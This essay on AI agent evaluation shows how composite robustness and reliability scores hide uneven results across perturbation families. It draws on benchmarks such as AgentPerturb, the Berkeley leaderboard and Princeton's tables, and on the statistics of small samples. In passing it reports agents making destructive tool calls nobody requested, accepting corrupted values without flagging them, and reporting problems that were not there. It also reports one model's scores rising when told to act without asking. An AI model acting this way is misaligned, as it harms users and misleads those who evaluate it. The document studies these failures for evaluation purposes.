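Agents 7 and 8 differ by only 0.01 in robustness score. Agent 7 loses no success to tool faults but keeps only 0.70 of it when testers reword the request. Agent 8 keeps 0.84 under rewording and 0.81 under tool faults, its lowest result. With three families and a composite of 0.88, no single result can be below 0.64, so agent 7's results are nearly as uneven as its score allows.

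Agent 7 completes about 49 of 165 tasks on clean runs and about 35 when the requests are reworded. If rewording caused no drop, its robustness score would be 0.98, equal to the top agent's, but its overall reliability would rise only from 0.74 to 0.77.

Agent 7 still completes more tasks than agent 8 in all three conditions, because it starts from a higher clean success rate. But its lead is about 12 percentage points when tools fail and about 2 when users reword their requests. A buyer who saw only 0.88 and 0.87 wouldn't know that the lead nearly disappears when users reword their requests.

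Agents with the same overall reliability score can differ widely in how they handle a particular perturbation. Agents 5, 7 and 10 all score 0.74, but when tasks are reworded they keep 88%, 70% and 63% of their success, respectively. Agents 1 and 9 both score 0.76, but when data formats change, agent 1 loses nothing and agent 9 loses almost a quarter of its success. Agent 9 makes up the difference with better results on consistency and predictability.

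The same thing happens at the top of the longer list on Princeton's *Benchmark*, a GAIA page that covers 15 agents and gives different figures. The agent with the highest overall reliability, 0.85, keeps 0.77 of its success under rewording and ranks tenth of the 15 in that family. The runner-up, at 0.84, keeps 0.96. The leader ranks higher overall because the two are equal on consistency and its 0.11 advantage on predictability outweighs its 0.08 deficit on robustness.

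Multiplying clean success by the retention ratio gives the share of reworded tasks each agent completes, about 53% for the leader and 70% for the runner-up. Someone who checks an agent's stated confidence before acting on its answers might reasonably accept that gap in exchange for better predictability, but they would need the separate results to know they were making that trade.

### A missing function on the Berkeley leaderboard

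The multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has four variants. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) found that all four share the same 200 conversations. The base variant gives the model everything it needs. The missing-function variant withholds a function the model needs on one turn and supplies it on the next. The missing-parameter variant withholds and then supplies a detail of the user's request in the same way. The fourth variant gives the model a long context.

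Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticQwen*, trained small models to use tools and compared them with existing ones. These are four of their results, in percent, with the mean of the four variants added:

| Model | Base | Missing function | Missing parameter | Long context | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 47.0 | 14.0 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 33.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.5 | 43.0 | 30.5 | 33.0 | 39.3 |
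| Qwen3-8B | 35.5 | 35.0 | 20.5 | 21.5 | 28.1 |
| AgenticQwen-30B-A3B | 60.0 | 52.0 | 29.0 | 55.5 | 49.1 |

Qwen3-30B-A3B completes 94 of the 200 base conversations but only 28 when a function is missing. In EvalScope's sample output, the multi-turn score is the plain mean of the four variants, so this 33-point gap lowers that score by 8.25 points. Multi-turn tasks make up 30% of the overall score, which therefore drops by about 2.5 points. A 12.4-point gain in web search would offset that drop, even if the model got no better at handling a missing function.

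Qwen3-8B's score barely drops when a function is missing, and it beats Qwen3-30B-A3B by 21 points on that variant. Its mean is still 5.5 points lower because it does worse on the other three variants.

Lyu and colleagues' own summary column combines these four results with three from a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B scores 36.2 in this column and Qwen3-32B scores 36.0. The two are nearly tied even though Qwen3-30B-A3B is 29 points behind on the missing-function variant, because it does better on long contexts and customer service.

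A large gain on one variant can also make an improvement look broader than it is. Lyu and colleagues trained AgenticQwen-30B-A3B from Qwen3-30B-A3B, raising the mean by 15.5 points. Most of the gain came from the missing-function variant, which rose from 14 to 52. The mean hides that the missing-parameter result rose by only one point. Because the base result rose by 13, relative degradation on the missing-parameter variant increased from 40% to 52%.

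A separate result for one perturbation can still be hard to interpret. The "missing function" score is only an indirect measure of whether a model notices that it lacks a tool, because a guess on the ungraded turn counts against the model only if its effects spoil a later check. *Asking Earns Nothing* reports that when one added line told GPT-5.4 to act without asking questions, its official scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points on the two variants with missing information and on matching base conversations, with no detectable change in how well it judged when to act. The 14% for Qwen3-30B-A3B shows that something goes wrong when a function arrives late, but finding out what requires reading the transcripts.

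### Broad and concentrated losses in AgentPerturb

*AgentPerturb* forms its twelve families by crossing four targets with three types of change. The targets are the user's request, the written procedures that govern the task, the context carried over from earlier interaction, and the tool descriptions and formats. The changes are removing information from a target, adding irrelevant information to it, and making something in it incorrect. Xu and colleagues ran ten models on 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, once without changes and once for each family.

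The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents, a relative drop of 21.8%, and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon, a drop of 26.4%. Individual models lost between 2.5% and 46.6% of their score on APEX-Agents and between 11.6% and 55.6% on Toolathlon. Qwen3.8-Max and Hunyuan-3-High had the same clean score on APEX-Agents, but Qwen3.8-Max lost 43.1% of it, almost three times as much as Hunyuan-3-High.

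The two benchmark averages are fairly close, but the losses are spread differently across the perturbation families. Xu and colleagues examined these losses in the five models with results for every family on both benchmarks. On APEX-Agents, several families involving procedures or irrelevant information caused similar losses, with incorrect procedures slightly ahead. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request caused far larger losses than any other perturbation. The obvious first repair for tasks like Toolathlon's would target missing information, for example by training the agent to ask for it, while no single repair stands out for tasks like those in APEX-Agents.

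Averaging by target or by type can hide a severe failure in one family. On Toolathlon, the user's request was the most damaging target and missing information was the most damaging type. Xu and colleagues attribute both results to one family, missing information in the user's request, rather than to two general weaknesses. A loss of d in that family adds d/3 to the average loss for its target, d/4 to the average for its type and only d/12 to the average for the whole benchmark.

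Fixing the most damaging family would still leave most of the loss. The five models average 25.6 on clean Toolathlon tasks and 18.4 under perturbation, a drop of 7.2 points. Even if removing user information had reduced their success to zero, that family, as one of twelve, would account for only 25.6/12, or 2.1 points, of the drop. At least 70% of the loss must therefore come from the other eleven families, which lower the models' scores by an average of at least about 5.5 points each.

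The broad pattern on APEX-Agents needs a different caution, because it averages over models as well as tasks. DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 41.0 points and Qwen3.8-Max lost 27.6, together 83% of the five models' total loss, while Kimi-K3 lost one point. The pattern may mostly reflect two fragile models, and it is of little use for predicting what would lower Kimi-K3's score. On Toolathlon, the five losses are much more alike, between 4.9 and 9.0 points.

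Success rates also don't measure how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent uses. Under perturbation, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73% more tokens on average, and the model completed 44% fewer tasks per million tokens. The median number of tokens per successful run barely changed because a few very long runs caused the increase, so the median alone would not have shown the problem.

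### Cancellation within a family

Publishing a result for every family doesn't end compensation, because each of those results is an average over tasks. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks when one evaluation can support a claim about another setting, and argues that a stable average can discard information that the claim depends on. Let δᵢ be the change in the score on item i when testers alter the conditions, with N items in all. Reynolds separates two quantities:

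net change = (δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_N) / N

item instability = (|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δ_N|) / N

If one item improves by 0.20 and another gets worse by 0.20, their net change is zero and their instability is 0.20.

Reynolds takes the instability measure and the data from Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026). *The Illusion of Robustness* tested eight language models on questions from four benchmarks, with and without about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question. The models answered single questions rather than acting as agents with tools. Each model answered every question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it (twice for each of ten different texts).

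Across the 32 combinations of model and benchmark, Reynolds reports a median absolute net change of 0.0068 and a median instability of 0.0678. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, while accuracy on individual questions moved by almost seven.

Some of those seven points are probably noise. A model's answers vary between runs even on the same input, and absolute values can't cancel, so this random variation always adds to instability. Zhang and colleagues estimate the noise by resampling the answers that models gave without the extra text, then subtract it. The median of their 32 adjusted figures is about 0.040, which suggests that Reynolds's figure includes the noise. Even after the adjustment, individual questions move about six times as much as the average.

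The changes in score are also uneven across questions. Zhang and colleagues calculate the average loss on the tenth of questions where the extra text hurt each model's performance most, again after adjusting for noise. GPT-4.1 had no net change on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but lost 19.7 points on its worst-affected tenth. Mistral-Large-3 lost 3.0 points overall on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 53.2 on its worst-affected tenth. The affected questions differed largely between models, so testers couldn't find them in advance by looking for badly written items.

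Instability doesn't capture every problem either. Reynolds constructs three sets of 100 items, all with a net change of zero:

- In the first set, no item changes.
- In the second, 50 items improve by 0.20 and 50 get worse by 0.20.
- In the third, no item changes, but ten items have a high expected loss, 0.80, both before and after the perturbation.

Instability distinguishes the second set from the other two. Distinguishing the first from the third requires the absolute results, because a failure that was already there doesn't count as a change. An agent could have a retention ratio of 1.00 in any of these situations. The top agent in the GAIA table keeps its full success rate when tools fail, but it fails 62% of clean tasks.

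### When a small movement is right

If a disturbance is rare and the failures it causes do little harm, a severe weakness to it should barely affect an agent's composite score. Reporting that weakness in its own row could lead buyers to reject a good agent over a problem they will almost never encounter.

Whether the average gives this failure the right weight depends on the user's work. The Berkeley leaderboard gives its missing-function variant 7.5% of the overall score, and Qwen3-30B-A3B loses 2.5 points there. That loss is the right size for a user who meets missing functions in 7.5% of tasks, if a failure there does as much harm as any other. For a user who meets them in 1% of tasks, the same weakness lowers overall success by a third of a point, and for one who meets them in 30%, by 10 points. If each of these failures did ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, a weight of 7.5%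 would be right for a user who meets missing functions in only 0.8% of tasks.

The argument that a failure will be rare in practice is more convincing for missing functions than for rewording. A company usually decides which functions its agent has and can check before launch that none are missing. But it can't control how customers phrase their requests, and few of them will write like the author of a benchmark. Rarity therefore doesn't excuse Agent 7's loss of 30% of its successes under rewording.

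The severity of failures is harder to find than their frequency, because most benchmarks record only whether the agent succeeded. The Berkeley multi-turn scoring does not penalize extra actions that leave the final state correct, so a model can delete a file and recreate it without losing points. Kovalenko and Redchych identified 24 of the 128 available functions as destructive, meaning they delete or overwrite data, move money, reach other people or act on the physical world. They then rescored 11 open models, counting a conversation as a failure if the model made a destructive call that nobody had requested. The leading model lost 14.5 points. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders, so ignoring destructive calls had distorted the gaps between models more than their order.

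The harm a failure does also depends on whether anyone notices it. Xu and colleagues read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the clean version. In 27 of them, the model's output never noted that a value or conclusion might be wrong. In 13, the first visible error was accepting a corrupted value and using it in later work. An agent that stops and reports a problem may delay its user by a few minutes, but a wrong figure in a finished report can affect a business decision. A success rate counts each of these as one failure. The 30 runs all come from one model, so they don't show how common silent failures are among agents in general.

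An average that uses the right frequencies and costs can be accurate for an organisation as a whole but wrong for some of the people it serves. Reynolds gives the invented example of a law firm whose lawyers review memos drafted by an AI system. After review, 1 of 200 memos about termination clauses has a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 about notice periods. The firm accepts a defect rate of up to 3%. If four fifths of its requests concerned termination clauses and the rest concerned notice periods, the overall rate would be 2.2%, within the limit, even though 9% of the memos about notice periods would have serious defects.

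Reynolds has the firm judge each kind of request separately, so that good results on termination clauses can't make up for bad ones on notice periods. With an overall defect rate of 2.2%, requests about notice periods would account for about 80% of the defective memos, although they make up only 20% of requests.

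## Whether agents that resist one perturbation resist the others

If agents that cope with tool faults also cope with rewordings and changed formats, readers can estimate an agent's result in each family of perturbations fairly well from its composite score, but if results in different families are largely unrelated, they can infer almost nothing about any one family.

### Measures and indices

A score built from several results can follow one of two models. In a reflective model, one underlying trait causes all the results, as the temperature of a room causes the readings on every thermometer in it. In a formative model, the results make up the score, as income, education and occupation make up socioeconomic status. A pay rise improves someone's socioeconomic status without changing their education. *Indexing vs. Measuring*, a note on measurement theory, proposes keeping the word "measure"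 for reflective scores and calling formative ones indices.

*Position* gives the usual equation for a reflective model:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

For robustness, Xᵢ is an agent's result in family i and ξ is its general robustness. The loading λᵢ is how strongly results in that family depend on general robustness, αᵢ is a constant for the family, and εᵢ is everything else that affects the result, including chance.

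If this model is right, the choice of weights matters little, because every family imperfectly measures the same trait. Averaging also cancels much of the error. *Measurement Scales*, a textbook chapter, explains that an average of k interchangeable items with independent errors has 1/k of the error variance of a single item. The composite would also help predict how an agent will handle untested perturbations.

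A formative index has none of these properties. It is defined by its weights, so dropping tool faults from the formula changes what the score measures.

The reflective model can be tested. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), an audit of a safety benchmark, argues that if a single trait drives the responses, one dimension should account for how models pass and fail. For robustness, that means agents' results on different perturbation families should correlate, and the shared trait should explain the correlations.

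### Which tasks break together

Xu and colleagues looked for such correlations in *AgentPerturb*, whose twelve families form 66 pairs. They used 75 combinations of model and task (25 tasks, so three models) and worked in four steps:

1. For each combination and family, subtract the perturbed score from the clean score and divide by the model's average clean score.
2. Rank these losses within each family.
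3. Remove the part of each rank that the clean score on the task and the identity of the model can predict.
4. Correlate what remains between every two families.

A correlation of 1 would mean that two families hurt the same tasks in the same order, and 0 would mean no relation.

| What the two families share | Pairs | Mean correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same target (such as the user's request) | 12 | 0.45 | 0.35 to 0.56 |
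| Same type of change (such as missing information) | 18 | 0.37 | 0.26 to 0.49 |
| Neither | 36 | 0.39 | 0.27 to 0.51 |

Correlations between pairs of perturbation families range from 0.13 to 0.66. Their intervals are wide, with a median width of 0.51, but 58 of the 66 exclude zero, so agents that resist one family clearly tend to resist others.

Xu and colleagues offer weak evidence for their conclusion that sensitivity depends more on where information is disturbed than on how. The interval for the gap between 0.45 and 0.37 runs from 0.00 to 0.15, and the two most strongly correlated perturbations (missing context and incorrect user requests) share neither target nor type.

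### A consistent average that predicts poorly

The mean of all 66 correlations is about 0.40. Standardised alpha, a common index of a test's consistency, depends only on this mean correlation r and the number of families k:

alpha = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r) = (12 × 0.40) / (1 + 11 × 0.40) = 0.89

Most test makers would be satisfied with 0.89. It means if testers replaced the twelve families with twelve others that correlate just as strongly, the old and new averages would correlate at 0.89.

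The average is a much worse guide to any one family. If every pair of families correlates at 0.40, the first principal component, which is the best single summary of the twelve results, explains (1 + 11 × 0.40)/12, or 45%, of their total variance. Edwards (2011) notes that principal components fit the formative view, while reflective measurement is based on the common factor model, which separates shared variance from the rest. Under that model, a common factor would explain only 40% of the total variance, so the 45% figure overstates how much a shared trait would explain.

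More families raise alpha but hardly improve prediction:

| Families | Alpha | Variance in one family that the average of the others explains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 12 | 0.89 | 35% |
| 22 | 0.94 | 37% |

With twelve families, predicting the twelfth result from the other eleven typically gives an error about 80% as large as guessing the overall mean.

A high alpha doesn't show that there is a single trait. If the twelve families fell into two groups of six, with correlations of 0.88 within each group and zero between them, the mean correlation would still be 0.40 and alpha would still be 0.89, but the average score would mix two unrelated traits. The *AgentPerturb* correlations are too evenly spread for a split that extreme, but alpha alone couldn't have ruled it out.

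### From tasks to models

These correlations are about which tasks break, not which models are robust. Step 3 removes each model's own average, so a model that lost very little in every family would look the same as one that lost a great deal in all of them.

Some of the 0.40 may reflect differences in task difficulty rather than sensitivity to perturbations, because each model attempted each version of a task only once. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of completing one task and a 95% chance of completing another, perturbed or not, and succeeds at both on the clean run. It will then fail most of the twelve perturbed versions of the harder task and almost none of the easier one. All twelve families will seem to hurt the same task, though none had any effect. Controlling for the clean score can't correct this, because the two clean scores were identical.

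Someone choosing between models needs correlations across models. Several published tables contain enough results to calculate them, including the Princeton tables for τ-bench and GAIA shown earlier:

| Results | Families compared | Agents | Correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Four families, six pairs | 7 | 0.00 to 0.71, mean 0.40 |
| Wang and colleagues, τ²-bench | Tool noise and user noise | 25 | 0.2 |
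| Wang and colleagues, VitaBench | Tool noise and user noise | 25 | 0.7 |
| Princeton, GAIA | Three families, three pairs | 12 | 0.49 to 0.69, mean 0.58 |
| Princeton, τ-bench | Three families, three pairs | 13 | −0.52 to 0.66, mean 0.01 |

(The first row correlates the ranks of success rates. The others correlate retention ratios, and the 25 agents include some models both with and without extended reasoning.)

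The zero correlation in the first row is between changes to a tool's name or description and corrupted tool output. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked second of seven models when names or descriptions changed, with 95.8% success, and last when output was corrupted, with 31.9%. With only seven models, even a rank correlation of 0.71 could easily arise by chance.

Wang and colleagues found that tool noise usually lowers agents' performance by 20% to 30%, while user noise lowers it by around 10%. They argue that a model can often repair a garbled request from its knowledge of language, but can't work out the true state of the world from misleading tool results. The explanation is plausible, but the difference in average performance loss doesn't show that resisting each kind of noise takes a separate ability, since hard and easy exam questions can test the same skill.

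Their results by model are more informative. On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, how well a model withstands tool noise barely predicts how well it withstands user noise. The correlation is 0.2, and it falls almost to zero without OpenAI's o3, which had the highest retention ratio under both. The correlation of 0.7 on VitaBench, which covers tasks such as food delivery, is probably too high. Both retention ratios have the same clean score as their denominator, so a lucky clean run lowers both and inflates the correlation. This matters more on VitaBench because its clean scores are lower.

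The last-ranked agent on the Princeton τ-bench page skews this comparison, as it did the effective weights. Without that agent, the correlation between robustness to tool faults and robustness to rewording falls from 0.66 to 0.04.

Even "tool faults" may cover more than one weakness. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that agents treated a failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong. The paper concludes that agents respond to error messages rather than to the content of what a tool returns. If so, training an agent to retry after a timeout would not help it when a tool returns the wrong price, and a tool-fault score based only on timeouts would not measure that weakness.

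### From one benchmark to another

Robustness rankings can also change with the tasks, which suggests that robustness is not a stable trait of a model. Xu and colleagues found that their ten models' robustness rankings on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon were almost independent; the relative degradations they report have a rank correlation of 0.05. Claude Opus 5 ranked sixth on APEX-Agents and first on Toolathlon, while GLM-5.1 ranked eighth and third.

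Chance could account for much of this reshuffling. Hunyuan-3-High's relative loss of 48% on Toolathlon is based on only 4 completed clean tasks out of 25. If it had completed 3, the loss would have been 31%. With only ten models, the data are also compatible with a true correlation anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.65.

Wang and colleagues ran each task four times, tested more models, and found more stability. Across the same 25 agents, retention ratios on τ²-bench and VitaBench correlate at about 0.7 under tool noise and about 0.3 under user noise. The two benchmarks' ratios come from separate clean runs, so a shared clean score can't inflate the correlations.

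Resistance to tool noise therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a model, at least across conversations with simulated users. This stability doesn't seem to extend to search. Retention ratios under tool noise on document-retrieval questions barely correlate with those on either of the other benchmarks.

In these data, tool-noise results on τ²-bench correlate at 0.7 with tool-noise results on VitaBench, but at only 0.2 with user-noise results on τ²-bench. A company that expects unreliable tools would therefore learn more from a tool-noise result on similar tasks than from a user-noise result on its own tasks. A composite score that mixes the two kinds of noise would dilute the more useful result.

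The kind of task also affects the robustness of reward models, which score other models' answers during training. *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes one that resists perturbation very well on code but is highly vulnerable on safety questions.

### Competence as a common cause

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, defend a view close to the reflective one, with task competence as the underlying trait. They argue that once a model has mastered a task, it will be robust on that task however it is presented. They gave nine language models 100 examples from each of six datasets, each in 24 versions that varied the wording, the worked examples in the prompt, the randomness of the output and other details. They counted a model as robust on an example only if all 24 answers agreed.

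Performance explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness. The kind of perturbation made little difference to performance, so Ashury-Tahan and colleagues describe different perturbations as largely equivalent sources of noise. If that held for agents, testers could choose almost any mix of kinds of perturbation and get much the same ranking.

But the 92.4% figure combines easy and hard datasets, and competence is a weaker predictor of how models differ in robustness on the same dataset. On IMDB, a set of film reviews that models label as positive or negative, all nine models scored between 95% and 97%, while their robustness ranged from 81% to 94%. On BoolQ, a reading test, two versions of gpt-oss differed by one point in performance but 22 points in robustness. The perturbations were also all light changes to prompts or settings. An agent can fully understand a request and still accept incorrect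 output from a broken tool, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not extend to tool use.

Rabanser and colleagues answer a similar objection, that reliability is redundant because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. They agree that this is true of a model that never fails, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tasks.

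The Princeton results partly support both sides. On GAIA, the six agents with the highest clean success are also the six most robust, which may be why all three families correlate there. On τ-bench, the agent with the highest clean success ranks eighth for robustness.

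## What a detailed table costs in certainty

A table with a row for each perturbation family keeps information that an average loses, but each row is based on far fewer runs. At the sample sizes now common in agent testing, a reader often can't tell whether a low score in one row reflects a real weakness or chance.

### The error in one cell

Suppose an agent attempts n tasks once each and succeeds on a share p of them. The standard error of p is roughly how far it typically falls from the agent's true success rate on tasks of that kind:

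SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

Xu and colleagues ran each family on 25 tasks per benchmark. An agent that completes 5 of the 25, or 20%, has a standard error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 25) = 0.08, or 8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side, so the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 36%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

Averaging over families helps less than the number of runs suggests. If k families use the same tasks, and an agent's results on a task have a correlation of r between any two families, the error of the average is

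SE of average = SE × √((1 + (k − 1)r) / k)

A task that is hard in one family is usually hard in the others, so results across families are correlated. With r = 0.4, an illustrative value, a composite of 12 families has an error of about 5.4 points, only about a third less than the 8 points for a single row. If the results were independent (r = 0), the error would be 2.3 points. At r = 0.4, the 300 runs behind the composite give about as much precision as 56 runs on separate tasks, and adding more families on the same 25 tasks could not bring the error below 5.1 points.

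### Pairing clean and perturbed runs

Most tables report a drop from the clean score, and that score has its own error. If testers used different tasks for the clean and perturbed runs, one set might be harder. If they used the same tasks for both, much of the effect of task difficulty cancels out. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, make this point about comparing two models on the same questions, and add that it depends on the two sets of results being positively correlated.

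Let b be the share of tasks that an agent completes only on the clean run, and c the share that it completes only under perturbation. The drop is b − c, and its standard error is

SE of drop = √((b + c − (b − c)²) / n)

If an agent completes 8 of 25 tasks on the clean run and 5 of 25 under perturbation, its success rate drops by 12 percentage points. If the two runs used different tasks, the standard error of that drop would be 12.3 points. If they used the same tasks, and the agent lost four of its successes and gained one, the standard error would be 8.6 points. Without this pairing, testers would need about twice as many tasks in each run for the same precision.

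Even with pairing, a drop of 12 points with a standard error of 8.6 could easily be due to chance. The retention ratio is similarly uncertain, at 0.63 with a standard error of about 0.22.

All twelve rows for an agent also share one clean run, so a lucky success in that run inflates every drop. Adding clean runs is therefore efficient, because each one makes all twelve comparisons more precise.

### False alarms in a table of 120 cells

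A full table for ten models and twelve perturbation families has 120 cells. If no perturbation had any effect and testers checked each cell at the 5% significance level, about six cells would still look significant on average. If the cells were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 99.8%. Real cells share tasks and clean runs, so their false alarms tend to occur together. The average is still six, but one table might have none and another fifteen.

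Perturbations clearly lower scores overall, so readers usually want to know which rows are worse than others. That question involves even more comparisons, because twelve families form 66 pairs for each model. About three of those pairs would differ "significantly" by chance.

Xu and colleagues checked whether perturbations change the length of a run. Two of their 28 comparisons were significant at the 5% level. Changes to the user's request slightly shortened interactions, and changes to earlier context slightly lengthened outputs. Chance alone would produce 1.4 such results on average, and they rightly decline to treat either as strong evidence.

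The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.04% for 120 cells. With paired tasks, a drop would be significant only if the agent lost at least 13 tasks, even if it gained none. No model completed as many as 13 of the 25 clean Toolathlon tasks, so no cell on that benchmark could show a significant drop, however harmful the perturbation.

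Some cells couldn't show a significant drop even without a correction. Hunyuan-3-High completed 4 clean Toolathlon tasks. If a perturbation had made it fail all four, a standard two-sided test would give a p-value of 0.125, meaning that a result at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight if the perturbation did nothing. A row can therefore show no significant drop even when the agent has lost every success. Less strict corrections, which limit the share of false alarms among flagged cells, can't make a drop from four successes significant.

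### Different edits inside one family

A finer table might still be worth its noise, because a family can mix perturbations with very different effects. Xu and colleagues examined 67 changes to tool descriptions and formats, all for Hunyuan-3-High, and grouped them by the kind of edit:

| Edit | Example | Cases | Drop in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a tool's description | Claim that a file reader accepts only certain file types | 19 | 21.1 points |
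| Change a list of allowed actions | Remove "list" from a calendar tool's actions | 6 | 16.7 points |
| Remove a tool | Hide the file reader | 19 | 5.3 points |
| Add a fake tool | Offer a folder-compression tool that doesn't exist | 23 | 4.3 points |

Together the edits lower scores by about 10 points, which doesn't describe the effect of any of the four well. Even a single family includes different kinds of edits. Xu and colleagues' examples of removing a tool and of changing its allowed actions both come from the missing-information family.

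They asked whether larger edits do more damage, and found that the smallest edit did the most. Their explanation is that an agent can still call a tool with a false description and gets no error message, so it has no sign that it has misunderstood the tool. A missing or fake tool is easier to notice or work around. This fits the finding in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* that agents respond to explicit errors much more often than to plausible wrong values. Successful runs with a rewritten description also used about 98,000 more tokens on average than clean runs.

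The explanation may well be right, but it rests on only a few tasks. A drop of 21.1 points over 19 cases is a net loss of four tasks, and a drop of 4.3 points over 23 cases is a net loss of one. If no task in either group improved, an exact test of the difference between the groups gives a p-value of about 0.16. Xu and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the groups differ in size and in the tasks they contain.

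### How three benchmarks divide the same disturbances

Testers choose the families before any agent runs, and that choice limits which weaknesses a table can reveal. The same disturbance can have its own row in one benchmark, share a row in another and be absent from a third:

| Disturbance | Xu and colleagues | Rabanser and colleagues | Gupta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text in the request | Own family | Absent at the published strength | Part of wording changes |
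| Fact missing from the request | Own family | Absent | Absent |
| Renamed data field | Part of incorrect tool information | Part of format changes | Part of tool faults |
| Tool timeout | Absent | Part of tool faults | Part of tool faults |

An agent that never asks for missing details could still do very well in the second and third columns. On Toolathlon, missing details were by far the most damaging family of perturbations.

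Perturbation families with the same name can also differ between benchmarks. For τ-bench, the format family of Rabanser and colleagues changes only the tools and the data they return. For GAIA, it also changes the question by putting "paris" in lower case and adding "Please" and "Thank you", changes that overlap with rewording. An agent that does badly on "changed format" in both benchmarks may have two separate problems.

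The Princeton tool-fault family mixes seven kinds of fault. Nine in ten faults are timeouts, server errors, rate limits or failed connections, all of which produce an explicit error. The rest are truncated, malformed or empty responses, and none is a plausible but wrong value. Few of these faults seem to reach the agent. In the published pseudocode, a fault begins on 20% of tool calls, but the surrounding software then retries up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. About a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) remain after the retries, so they affect about 2% of all tool calls. An agent that makes ten calls would encounter a fault in about one run in five. This may partly explain the near-perfect retention ratios for tool faults in the Princeton results.

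Gupta sorts perturbations by intensity, with one scale for changes to the request and another for faults. Knowing the intensity is useful because a family of perturbations tested only at a mild setting can look harmless. But on Gupta's scales, the kind of perturbation changes with the strength. The lower wording level swaps in synonyms, reorders constraints and changes date formats. The next level adds irrelevant text, corrections partway through the task and full paraphrases. When success drops from one level to the next, a reader can't tell which addition caused it.

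To separate the faults, Gupta ran each of three kinds alone and then a mixture, with 80 runs for each condition (20 tasks, two agent designs, two runs each):

| Faults | Success | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts only | 98.75% | 1 |
| Partial responses only | 97.50% | 2 |
| Mixture | 96.25% | 3 |
| Rate limits only | 93.75% | 5 |

Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, and suggests that agents may adapt better to varied faults because a mixture did less damage than rate limits alone. The first conclusion rests on a difference of four runs between the best and worst conditions, which gives a p-value of about 0.2 even if all the runs are treated as independent. Adaptation isn't needed to explain the second result, because a mixture of faults should score somewhere between the individual faults. The success rates for the three faults tested separately average 96.7%, almost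 exactly the mixture's rate. Gupta acknowledges that tight intervals on rare failures might take more than 10,000 runs.

### Where splitting should stop

Any family of perturbations can be split further, down to the single altered task. Reynolds's argument about averages suggests that testers should keep any detail that a later claim depends on and stop splitting there. If two perturbations call for the same repair and every user meets them in the same proportion, testers lose little by averaging them. False descriptions and fake tools should have separate rows because they call for different repairs. An engineer might fix the first by training the agent to check how a tool really behaves, and the second by making it confirm that a tool exists.

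But there must also be enough data to distinguish the rows. If the true losses from those two edits were 21 and 4 points, testers would need roughly 60 cases of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With about 20 of each, it makes sense to run more before ranking the two edits.

People who audit AI systems for fairness have long faced the same problem with groups of users. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) studied a model that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. Splitting 5,000 patients by race, age and gender gave 32 groups. Nearly half had fewer than 25 patients, and the group of Hispanic women over 80 had only six.

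Herlihy and colleagues suggest testing whether extra detail improves a statistical model's fit to the results. Adding race, age and gender improved the fit for three of six performance measures, including accuracy, but made no detectable difference for the rate at which the evaluated model missed patients who did return. They warn that the intervals for that rate were too wide to be conclusive, so the result should not be read as proof of equal performance. Similarly, when two perturbation families have 25 tasks each, a statistical test that finds no difference between them is a poor reason to declare them equivalent.

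The twelve families of Xu and colleagues suit this kind of test. An additive model would give each of the four targets and three types of change its own effect and add the two, which takes 6 numbers instead of 12. It would work badly on Toolathlon, where a single combination dominates. If one family lowers the score by d points and the other eleven have no effect, the best additive fit assigns only d/2 to the harmful family and wrongly assigns d/4 to each of the other two with the same target.

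### Intervals and families fixed in advance

The easiest remedy is to print a confidence interval in every cell. The usual interval, the measured success rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, fails badly in small samples. If an agent completes none of 25 tasks, the standard error is zero and the interval contains only zero, which would mean the agent could never succeed. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals, which testers get by repeatedly resampling their data, also fell short of 95%.

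Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. The Wilson interval runs from 0% to 13% for 0 successes in 25 tasks, and from 9% to 39% for 5 successes. Readers also need to know what the error bars mean. Rabanser and colleagues draw theirs at one standard error, a range that covers the true value only about two thirds of the time.

Testers should also choose the families before they look at the results. The 67 tool edits could be grouped by the size of the edit, the tool, the profession or the length of the task, and every grouping is another chance to find a striking difference by luck. Grouping results afterwards is a good way to find ideas, provided testers then check them on new tasks.

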